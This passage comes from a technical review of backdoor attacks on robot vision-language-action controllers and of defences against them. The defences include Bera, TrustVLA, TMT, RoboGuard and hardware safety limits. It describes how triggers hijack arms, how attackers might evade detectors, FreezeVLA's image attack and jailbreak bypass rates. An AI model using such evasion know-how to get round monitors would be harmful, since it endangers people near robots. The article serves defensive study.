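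Bera then sorts the parts of the image into six groups by how much attention they receive in each of the middle and later layers, and keeps the group that receives the most. The researchers chose six to match the number of joints in the arm, although it isn't obvious how joints relate to the spread of attention over an image. If a part is both unusual and in the top group, Bera hides it, and a separate network redraws it from its surroundings. The controller then computes the arm's movement from the repaired image.

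The researchers tested Bera on real robots that had to grasp a drink can, lift a cube, pull out a tissue and shake hands. The backdoor made the robot do something hazardous, such as hit a teddy bear or collide with the table. The researchers used OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a VLA for robots with dexterous hands. The results table shows averages over the four tasks, with 30 trials per task.

| | OpenVLA alone | OpenVLA with Bera | DexGraspVLA alone | DexGraspVLA with Bera |
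|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carries out the attack when the trigger is in view | 93% | 5% | 93% | 8% |
| Robot completes the task without the trigger | 83% | 80% | 88% | 86% |

Even when Bera stopped the attack, the robot sometimes failed its task. With the trigger in view and Bera switched on, DexGraspVLA completed the task in 74% of trials, and in roughly one trial in six the robot apparently neither completed the task nor did what the attacker wanted. That is still a large improvement if the attack would have caused a collision.

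Knowing where to repair the image made a big difference. ZIP, a competing method, blurs and regenerates the whole image without using the controller's internal activity. With ZIP on OpenVLA, the attack still succeeded in 63% of trials, and task success without the trigger fell to 66%.

Despite the paper's title, the attention test contributed less than the test for unusual features. The researchers combined normal performance and resistance to attack into a score on which a robot that never moved would get 50. Bera averaged 87.5. It scored 78.8 without the attention test and 57.5 without the test for unusual features.

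The backdoors in these tests were probably easy to find. Li, Fu and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training data, about a hundred times the share that DropVLA needed in simulation, and the trigger in their main tests was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the camera's view. A backdoor triggered by a red bottle cap, which looked more natural in the scene, was harder to remove. They report no false-alarm rate, though the small loss of normal performance suggests that false alarms did little harm.

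### Uncertainty that becomes uniform

A controller normally has more information about some parts of a scene than others. Fu and colleagues found that when the trigger of a BadVLA or INFUSE backdoor came into view, the network's uncertainty became nearly the same across the whole image. TrustVLA uses this as a warning sign. It passes each token's hidden state through the layer that normally chooses words, converts the word scores into a total amount of evidence $E$, and calculates the uncertainty

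$$u = \frac{V}{E+2V},$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary.

Suppose $V$ is 100 and the parts of the image with the cup, the sink and the wall have 800, 300 and 100 units of evidence. Their uncertainties are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.33. If a trigger multiplies all the evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08. The uncertainty is now low even for the wall, and the gap between the cup and the wall has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.07.

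TrustVLA combines low uncertainty with the amount of evidence and with the spread of uncertainty in the first layer, because low uncertainty isn't always suspicious. It raises an alarm when the combined score is too high.

TrustVLA then looks for the cause among small image regions that receive more attention in the deep layers than in the network as a whole. It hides each region in turn, recalculates the score, and accepts a region as the cause only if hiding it brings the score back to normal. The region can cover at most 16 of the image's 256 parts. TrustVLA fills in an accepted region from its surroundings before the controller computes the next movement. If no region passes the test, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop.

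This is a better test than looking at an attention map. In one set of simulated rollouts with the BadVLA trigger, the robot completed 74% of tasks when the researchers chose the region by attention alone and 88% with the full method. A successful test shows that the region caused the alarm, but not that anyone planted a trigger there, since a harmless object might disturb the score in the same way. White and grey patches caused no alarms in 40 rollouts, but every rollout was of the same task.

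An attack's success rate is the share of normal task success that the robot loses when the trigger appears. Averaged over the four LIBERO groups, TrustVLA reduced this rate from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and to 2.2% for INFUSE. With BadVLA's trigger in view, OpenVLA completed none of its tasks without TrustVLA and between 84% and 98% with it. The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 rollouts with the BadVLA trigger and raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal ones. Giving the defence the trigger's exact location raised average task success only from 90% to 96%, so locating the trigger was a fairly small source of error.

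TrustVLA also worked on a real arm controlled by a backdoored π0.5, with a purple wooden block as the trigger. In a task with toy strawberries, the robot succeeded in 17 of 30 rollouts without the trigger, 1 of 30 with it, and 15 of 30 with both the trigger and TrustVLA. In a block-stacking task, the corresponding numbers were 28, 1 and 24. An unpoisoned π0.5 succeeded in 26 of 30 rollouts of the strawberry task, so here the backdoor had damaged the controller enough that a careful owner might have noticed before any trigger appeared.

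In normal operation, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a policy query that took a little over 100 milliseconds. The published averages imply that searching for the trigger took much longer, roughly 0.4 seconds per search. An arm that didn't pause during the search could travel some distance.

### Learning how normal activity changes between layers

TMT learns the normal pattern of activity in two places and raises an alarm if the activity in either one deviates from its normal pattern. This requires no assumptions about what a backdoor looks like.

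The "token manifold" branch examines the tokens $X$ that enter the language model. It uses flow matching, like π0.5's action head, so a network $f$ learns to predict $\epsilon - X$ from normal tokens mixed with random noise $\epsilon$. It also receives the average of the tokens from the previous policy query, as context. In use, TMT gives it the tokens without any noise. The noise is zero on average, so the best prediction is then $-X$, and the score is the remaining error

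$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

for $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each. As with RND, unfamiliar inputs should produce a larger error.

The "latent transition" branch monitors how the language model processes the tokens. A second network takes the activity in one layer as input and predicts how the next layer will change it. TMT averages only the largest prediction errors among the tokens, so that a disturbance in a small part of the image isn't diluted by the rest. A backdoor might make a layer do something it never does in normal operation, even when the tokens it starts from look ordinary.

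When the token branch flags a suspicious rollout on a familiar task, TMT checks whether the changes between layers were also abnormal. If they were, it selects the pair of layers with the largest deviation and monitors only that pair from then on. *TMT* calls this a confirmed incident, but the detector's own scores are the only confirmation. Nobody checks whether an attack took place, so a strange but harmless rollout could lead TMT to monitor the wrong layers.

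The researchers trained TMT on normal rollouts of three LIBERO Long tasks and tested it on the other seven, using a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT. The delay is the average number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm.

| Backdoor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay | Detection rate of token branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 100% |
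| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.3 queries | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 queries | 15.2% |

TMT's detection of 83.4% of GoBA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks is impressive, because this backdoor makes the robot pursue the wrong goal with competent movements. But almost all of these detections came from the branch that starts only after an earlier incident, so the figure applies to a robot that has already met the trigger once during a familiar task. If the trigger first appeared during an unfamiliar task, TMT would have only its token branch and would almost certainly miss a GoBA attack. The token branch is much better on familiar tasks, with detection rates of 95.4% for GoBA and 100% for DropVLA.

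The false alarms for GoBA would also be a nuisance, because a kitchen arm that performed 20 unfamiliar tasks would raise between one and two false alarms a day. For DropVLA, the problem is the delay of 5.7 queries, or about 45 movements at eight movements per query. A gripper that opens at once would have dropped the mug long before the alarm.

TMT's repair changes the controller itself, using a method called self-distillation. The researchers keep a frozen copy $\pi$ of the backdoored controller as a teacher and train a second copy $\pi_\psi$ as a student. They run two versions of each scene side by side, one without the trigger (with images $o$) and one with it (with images $\tilde{o}$). The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger, and both robots carry out its movements. The student learns to minimise the average of

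$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o)-\pi(o)\rVert^2+\lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o})-\pi(o)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to move as if the trigger weren't there. This doesn't require a clean controller, because the backdoored one already behaves well when the trigger is absent.

In preliminary tests on LIBERO, self-distillation raised the success rate with the trigger in view from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three backdoors, and lowered the normal success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. It could help only after someone has identified the trigger, such as the purple block or the toxic box, because the owner needs the trigger to create the second version of each scene. Running two identical scenes is also much harder in a real kitchen than in a simulator. The tests don't show whether the repaired controller still responds to a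 different trigger that the attacker planted as a backup.

### Whether internal activity adds anything

An owner who rents a controller usually can't read its internal activity, so it matters whether these defences work better than defences that don't need access to it. *TMT* offers the most direct comparison because it tests ten other detectors on the same backdoors. The table shows results for GoBA as detection rate/false-alarm rate. The real robot was a WidowX arm controlled by π0.5.

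| Detector | What it reads | Unfamiliar tasks, simulated | Familiar tasks, simulated | Unfamiliar tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Internal activity | 83% / 9% | 95% / 1% | 100% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | Internal activity | 18% / 51% | 19% / 22% | 0% / 8% |
| LogpZO | Image features and robot state | 0% / 41% | 100% / 12% | 67% / 0% |
| RND | Robot state | 1% / 37% | 86% / 3% | 100% / 0% |
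| STRIP | Movements proposed for altered images | 4% / 0% | 80% / 3% | Not tested |

TrustVLA caught every BadVLA rollout in these tests, but on GoBA it raised more false alarms than true ones when the tasks were unfamiliar. Its designers derived its warning signs from BadVLA and INFUSE, both of which make the task fail. GoBA instead gives the robot a different goal, so the network's uncertainty may not become uniform while the robot competently picks up a box. TrustVLA lists physical objects among the triggers it should handle, so GoBA isn't obviously outside its scope. However, a rival team adapted and ran TrustVLA for these tests, and its own designers might have got better results.

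RND's AUC for detecting GoBA was 0.19 on unfamiliar simulated tasks, but 0.97 after it was trained on normal rollouts of every task. The lower figure means that RND usually rated attacked rollouts as less suspicious than normal ones, possibly because a new task takes the arm to places it has never been, while the backdoor makes it repeat a movement that looks familiar.

On the real arm, however, RND matched TMT, catching every attack with no false alarms, although it used only the robot's state and had been trained on two other tasks. In these attacks, the sight of an eggplant triggered the backdoor, which made the robot pick up a knife instead of the carrot its owner had asked for. The attack probably moved the arm distinctively enough to show in the joint readings. With only two test tasks and 30 rollouts for each, this doesn't prove that RND is generally as good as TMT, but it does show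 that an owner can sometimes detect attacks without using the network's internal activity.

Some of TMT's advantage in simulation also comes from how the detection thresholds were set. STRIP, an external detector, alters the camera image in several ways and checks how the proposed movements change. Its AUC for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks was 0.94, close to TMT's 0.98, but it detected only 4% of attacks because its threshold, set on the three familiar tasks, was far too high for the unfamiliar ones. With a better threshold, it could have caught many more. STRIP was much weaker on the other two backdoors, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75 against TMT's 1.00, and it needs too many extra queries to keep up with the real arm.

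The researchers call most of their comparisons post hoc, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour their own method than a test with all the settings fixed in advance. TMT also learned from an earlier incident, whereas the other detectors learned only from normal rollouts. A fairer test would give one incident to every detector or to none of them.

TMT's lead on unfamiliar simulated tasks is still large enough to suggest that internal activity contains useful evidence of attacks. The case that interpretability helps is weaker. TMT's alarm works without an explanation of what its prediction errors represent. TrustVLA relies on an explanation of what a backdoor does inside the network, and it failed when a backdoor did something else. In Detect and Suppress, the probe detects the patch without the SAE, which is used only for the repair, where results were disappointing.

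Understanding how attacks change the controller's internal activity did help in two ways. First, knowing which changes to look for can partly replace missing data. Fu and colleagues compared TrustVLA's score with a generic anomaly detector, calibrating both on a small number of normal samples. Both caught every BadVLA and INFUSE attack. With five samples, TrustVLA's score had a false-alarm rate of 17% and the generic detector 37%, but with 40 samples the rates were almost the same (2.5% and 3.0%). Second, internal activity can help locate what to repair, which an alarm alone doesn't do. Bera and TrustVLA use it to find the part of the image that causes the trouble, and both restored far more of the robot's performance than methods that altered the whole image.

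### Attackers who know the defence

Only one of the four defences, TrustVLA, has been tested against an adaptive attacker, and the test was small. Fu and colleagues tried to create a backdoor that still worked but looked normal to TrustVLA. They trained two BadVLA models with an extra penalty whenever TrustVLA's measurements differed between images with and without the trigger. TrustVLA still flagged all 50 triggered rollouts of each model and none of the 50 normal ones, and it restored most or all of the lost performance.

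This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers tested only one group of LIBERO tasks and two penalty strengths, and they used a version of the more strongly penalised model from much earlier in its training. They also attacked only the alarm and didn't try to make the trigger hard to locate. Since the detector still caught everything, the penalty evidently didn't make the triggered activity look normal, and a more determined attacker might find a penalty that does. Fu and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from what they claim TrustVLA can withstand.

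Adaptive attacks on the other defences are also conceivable, though nobody has tried them. Someone with the weights and the probe from Detect and Suppress could optimise a patch to disturb the arm while keeping the probe's reading low. Against Bera, an attacker could choose a trigger with ordinary features, so that it passes the more important of the two tests. A backdoor's author, who controls part of the training, could penalise unusual changes between layers to evade TMT. Any of these attacks might fail, because each extra condition makes the attacker's task harder.

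Some attackers could defeat a defence without knowing about it. Leaving a patch in view is enough to defeat the repair in Detect and Suppress. Bera and TrustVLA repair images, so they can't remove a trigger that isn't in the image. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes such a trigger, a change in the robot's state, such as the position of its joints. The attack defeated three older defences adapted from image models, including one that directs the model's attention to meaningful parts of the picture. Syeda and Elmahallawy also point out that defences like Bera assume a visual trigger. TMT might detect a backdoor without one, because it also monitors how the language model processes its input, but it was tested only on triggers with a visible part.

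## Responding to an alarm and limiting harm

A detector can catch every attack and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an attacker targets one rollout in 10,000. On unfamiliar tasks, *TMT* reports a detection rate of 100% for the BadVLA backdoor and a false-alarm rate of 0.57%. In 10,000 rollouts, such a detector would raise one true alarm and 9,999 × 0.0057, or about 57, false ones. In general, the number of false alarms for each true one is

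$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{d\,p},$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts under attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With TMT's rates for GoBA, 83.4% and 8.57%, the result is about 1,030.

If the kitchen arm performed 50 rollouts a day, it would face an attack about once every 200 days. It would raise two false alarms a week at the lower false-alarm rate and more than four a day at the higher rate. If each alarm stopped the arm until someone inspected it, the residents would probably learn to restart the arm without inspecting it.

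An automatic response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in one real attack outweighs the disruption from responding to all the false alarms. With 57 false alarms per attack, slowing the arm for a few seconds is easily worthwhile. A full stop is worthwhile if the attack could burn someone, but perhaps not if it would only spoil the tea.

These ratios are rough. The 0.57% false alarm rate matches two false alarms in 350 normal rollouts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.07% to 2%, which gives between 7 and 200 false alarms per attack. The figure of one attack in 10,000 rollouts is an assumption. If attackers targeted one rollout in 100 instead, most alarms would be genuine at the 0.57% rate.

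Requiring a second monitor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the second monitor detects 90% of attacks, raises false alarms on 1% of normal rollouts, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Rollouts that set off both monitors would then include only about 6 false alarms for every 10 true ones. Real monitors are rarely independent, since an unfamiliar towel could set off both, and requiring both to agree also misses any attack that either one misses. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm trigger a minor response and require both for a disruptive one.

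### Choosing a response

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What can go wrong in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few seconds | The arm still makes the wrong movement, only later |
| Hold position | A pause | The load may be over a flame or pressing on someone |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The task may remain unfinished | The new controller may use the same misleading camera image |
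| Ask a person | Someone's attention | The person may answer too late or approve out of habit |
| Stop and cut the power | An inspection and a restart | The load may fall, or the robot itself may |

ActFovea, the safeguard by Yu and colleagues, combines several of these responses. It checks the images and the proposed movements, and each check can set a speed factor and limit how many movements the arm makes before the next policy query. ActFovea multiplies the two speed factors, so factors of 0.8 and 0.5 would reduce each movement to 40% of its size. It also uses the lower of the two movement limits. If either check triggers a hold, the hold takes priority.

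Permanently limiting and smoothing a robot's movements worked much worse than this graded response. When Yu and colleagues did this to π0, its success rate fell from 93.0% to 82.2% without an attack, and from 49.3% to 30.9% when an attack placed a pattern over the image. The attack therefore did more damage with these restrictions in place.

A hold also needs a time limit and a next step. In the tests with a frozen camera image, a simple pausing rule kept the arm on hold for almost 97% of policy queries but never ended the rollout. Yu and colleagues counted all of those rollouts as unprotected. ActFovea ended them in a defined stopped state, although its designers don't claim it prevents collisions.

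The simpler controller could be a fixed program that moves the arm along a recorded path to a tray, using only the joint readings. A printed pattern can't mislead it, but it can't detect a person in the way, so it should move slowly and with little force. Other systems return the robot to an earlier state. Li and colleagues describe RC-NF, a monitor that can do this and can raise an alarm within 100 milliseconds. This would help if the arm had misplaced a cup, but not if it had already poured the tea.

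### When stopping is dangerous

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that stopped a small physical robot arm after it had picked up a knife but before it could swing it. In another test, the safeguard stopped the arm just before it threw a wooden cube down onto a platform where, in the scenario, a person was lying. Both interventions prevented the planned harm but left the arm holding a dangerous object. This arm grips with a pump, so cutting all its power might have made it drop the cube. An emergency procedure therefore has to specify what the gripper does, separately from the joints.

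A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its legs, so a 40-kilogram robot may fall on the person who presses the button to cut its power. It would be safer for the robot to crouch or sit down first, but this requires a balance controller that still works when the VLA doesn't.

Attackers may also want the robot to stop. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that makes a VLA output a "do nothing" or end-of-sequence signal whatever its owner asks. The attack searches for rewordings of the instruction that best resist freezing, then adjusts the camera image until the model freezes even when given those rewordings. It changes no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 255.

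On LIBERO, the attack froze the three models tested in 60% to 95% of cases. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze SpatialVLA or π0. Images optimised for a single instruction froze OpenVLA in only 17.0% of cases and π0 in 2.5%. The attacker needs the model's weights and control over the digital image, so these results don't show that a sticker could do the same.

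A frozen arm is easy to overlook because it looks like one that has finished its task or is waiting for an order. An attack that freezes the arm may also last longer than one that causes wrong movements. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that a moving arm can change the camera's view and so disrupt the attack.

Stopping a robot automatically after an alarm gives attackers an easier way to disable it. The patch detector by Horiba and colleagues flagged every patch of random noise, so if its alarms stopped the robot, a visitor could disable it with a printed sheet of noise, without knowing the model's weights. An owner can limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence for a full stop. The robot should also call a person if it has stood still for too long with its task unfinished, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

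### Limits that don't depend on the network

A limit on speed works even if nobody notices the attack. It also gives a slow monitor more time. An arm moving at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$, with deceleration $a$, travels

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 65 cm. At a quarter of that speed, it travels only 12 cm.

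Restricted zones need a limit that tightens as the arm approaches. Engineers can use a control barrier function, in which $h$ is the distance to the edge of the zone and the arm must satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and $\alpha$ determines how early the arm slows down. If the hand is 4 cm from the hob's zone and $\alpha$ is 5 per second, the hand may approach at no more than 20 cm per second. If the VLA commands 30 cm per second towards the hob and 40 cm per second sideways, the safety program reduces the approach speed to 20 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because this is the permitted movement closest to the command. At the edge of the zone, the permitted approach speed is zero.

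Li and colleagues describe AEGIS, which applies this kind of correction to a VLA's movements. They distinguish fast checks, which run about 100 times a second, from slow ones, which use language models and run about once a second. The fast checks can prevent collisions in theory, but they also block some harmless movements. Repeated corrections can push the arm into positions that the VLA's training data didn't cover, which lowers its success rate.

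To limit force, the motor controller can make the arm behave like a spring. If the VLA sends the hand towards a point 10 cm beyond someone's arm, a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre produces a steady push of 20 newtons, while 1,000 newtons per metre produces 100 newtons. CompliantVLA, another system in the survey, adjusts the stiffness to suit the task. The manufacturer should still set a maximum that the model can't change, because deceptive inputs could otherwise cause the model to stiffen the arm.

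These limits apply regardless of what the robot is trying to do, so an arm can still put a plastic bowl on a hot hob if it moves slowly and gently. Closing off the hob would prevent that, but it would also stop the arm from putting a pan there.

The limits also need protection from an intruder who has taken over the robot's main computer. A separate safety controller, with its own processor and connection to the joint sensors, can sit between that computer and the motors. It should accept movement orders over the network but not changes to its limits. Changing those might instead require a physical key. Because the controller's program is small, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a VLA. A zone that moves with a person is harder to protect, because the controller needs a sensor that locates people, and an attacker might spoof that sensor too.

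### Checking a language model's plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which is meant to assess what a plan means before the robot carries it out. It is designed for robots whose language model writes a plan from named actions, such as "go to region 2".

A second language model receives general safety rules and a map of the people, objects and places around the robot. It never sees the user's request, which makes it hard to jailbreak. If the map shows a person in region 2, it might turn the rule against harming people into the constraint

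$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 2)},$$

meaning "never go to region 2". An ordinary program then checks the plan step by step. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies all of them.

The researchers proved that the resulting plan always obeys the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. In tests, RoboGuard failed when the constraints were wrong, for example when the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of simulations, making the model write constraints without reasoning step by step raised the attacks' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

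In the main simulations, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of RoboPAIR's jailbreaks from 92.3% to 2.3%. An adaptive attacker who could see the map, the constraints and RoboGuard's reasoning succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. On a real Jackal robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, though zero successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running. Some of RoboGuard's developers had also developed RoboPAIR, so they knew that attack well, but the team tested RoboGuard against few other kinds of attack.

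RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. In one real-world test, the map contained no people at first, so the robot was free to explore. RoboGuard added the constraint against approaching a person only after the robot had found one. If a patch hid the person from the camera, RoboGuard might never add that constraint. Its logic is also better suited to constraining which actions a robot chooses than to preventing hazards that depend on motion, such as how fast an arm swings. RoboGuard can't directly check OpenVLA, which doesn't output a plan.

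RoboGuard performed much worse in a later test. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five jailbreak methods to attack a robot whose actions were planned by GPT-4o, in a household simulator with hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. By their count, 82.1% of the attacks bypassed RoboGuard. Harm occurred in 23.9% of attacked episodes with RoboGuard, compared with 47.7% without any guardrail.

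These figures are slightly inconsistent. If RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes, it could have reduced harm by at most 18 percentage points, but harm fell by 24. Wang, Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot replan, so they may have counted some rejected and rewritten plans as bypasses. The harm rate is therefore more useful. It's still far above the original 2.3%, probably in part because rules and constraints that suit a robot driving around an office don't cover everything that can go wrong in a kitchen.

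RoboGuard also took 7.6 seconds per episode. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a general-purpose safety classifier, did slightly better in under a second when it checked only the text of the instruction. It left harm at 20.1% and blocked 2.7% of safe instructions. RoboSafe reduced harm the most, to 5.8%, but it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

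### What a built-in monitor needs

A supplier that won't expose a closed model's internal activity could run the monitor itself and return only a suspicion score, but the robot's owner would then have to trust the supplier's thresholds. Whoever runs an internal monitor will have to recalibrate it after each model update, because retraining changes what normal activity looks like.

The monitor has to finish before the arm carries out the movements it is checking. Suppose the arm makes eight movements at 50 a second, which takes 160 milliseconds, and the controller uses 100 of those milliseconds to compute the next eight. The monitor then has 60 milliseconds. Scoring the input tokens with *TMT* takes about 3 milliseconds, but a method that queries the controller again for ten altered images would take a second, which is too long. If a score arrives late, the robot should slow down rather than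 continue as if the movements had passed the check.

Running the monitor on separate hardware protects it from an intruder on the main computer only if the intruder can't falsify the data the monitor receives. The monitor's computer could therefore run its own copy of the VLA on images taken directly from the camera. This roughly doubles the computation required, so it makes more sense for an industrial arm than for one that serves tea.

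The supplier should also sign the weights digitally. An intruder who replaces the weights can also replace a checksum stored beside them, but the intruder can't produce a valid signature without the supplier's secret key. The robot should check the signature each time it loads the model, and check the monitor's program and thresholds in the same way.

Investigators will need the images, instructions, joint readings, proposed and executed movements, monitor scores and software versions, all with synchronized timestamps. Saving everything may be impractical, so the robot could keep the last minute in memory and store it permanently after an alarm. The log should go to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the robot delete old ones. The log should also include false alarms, which the owner needs to work out whether the alarm threshold is too low.

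### From trigger to safe state

Suppose a backdoor makes the kitchen arm put a plastic bowl on the hob whenever a purple mug is in view. With the layers described above, the sequence might go as follows (the times are invented).

1. Before the first task, the computer checks the signatures on the model and the monitor. They are valid, because the supplier released the model with the backdoor already in it. The safety controller limits the arm to 25 cm per second and closes off the hob, since nobody has turned the key that allows cooking.
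2. At 0 seconds, a resident asks for tea. The purple mug is on the counter, and the arm turns towards the bowl.
3. At 0.8 seconds, the internal monitor's score passes its lower threshold. The arm slows to half speed, and the computer saves the last minute of recordings. Most such alarms are false, so nobody receives a call yet.
4. At 3 seconds, the gripper closes on the bowl. A separate program with its own camera finds that the object doesn't match the request. With two alarms, the arm holds its position and keeps the gripper closed, and a screen asks the resident what to do.
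5. At 13 seconds, nobody has answered. A fixed program takes the arm slowly to a tray, lowers the bowl and opens the gripper.
6. The arm folds, its brakes engage and the safety controller cuts the motor power. Only a person can restart it.

If both monitors miss the attack, the arm carries the bowl towards the hob until the safety controller stops it at the edge of the closed zone. If the robot then stays still for ten seconds without explanation, it calls a person. An intruder on the main computer could disable the monitors and the call, but not the speed limit or the closed zone.

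The owner should then leave the VLA switched off and run the saved images through a copy of the model on another machine, once as recorded and once with the mug edited out. If the model reaches for the bowl only when the mug is visible, the mug is probably the trigger. Replacing the model would then be safer than retraining it to ignore the mug.
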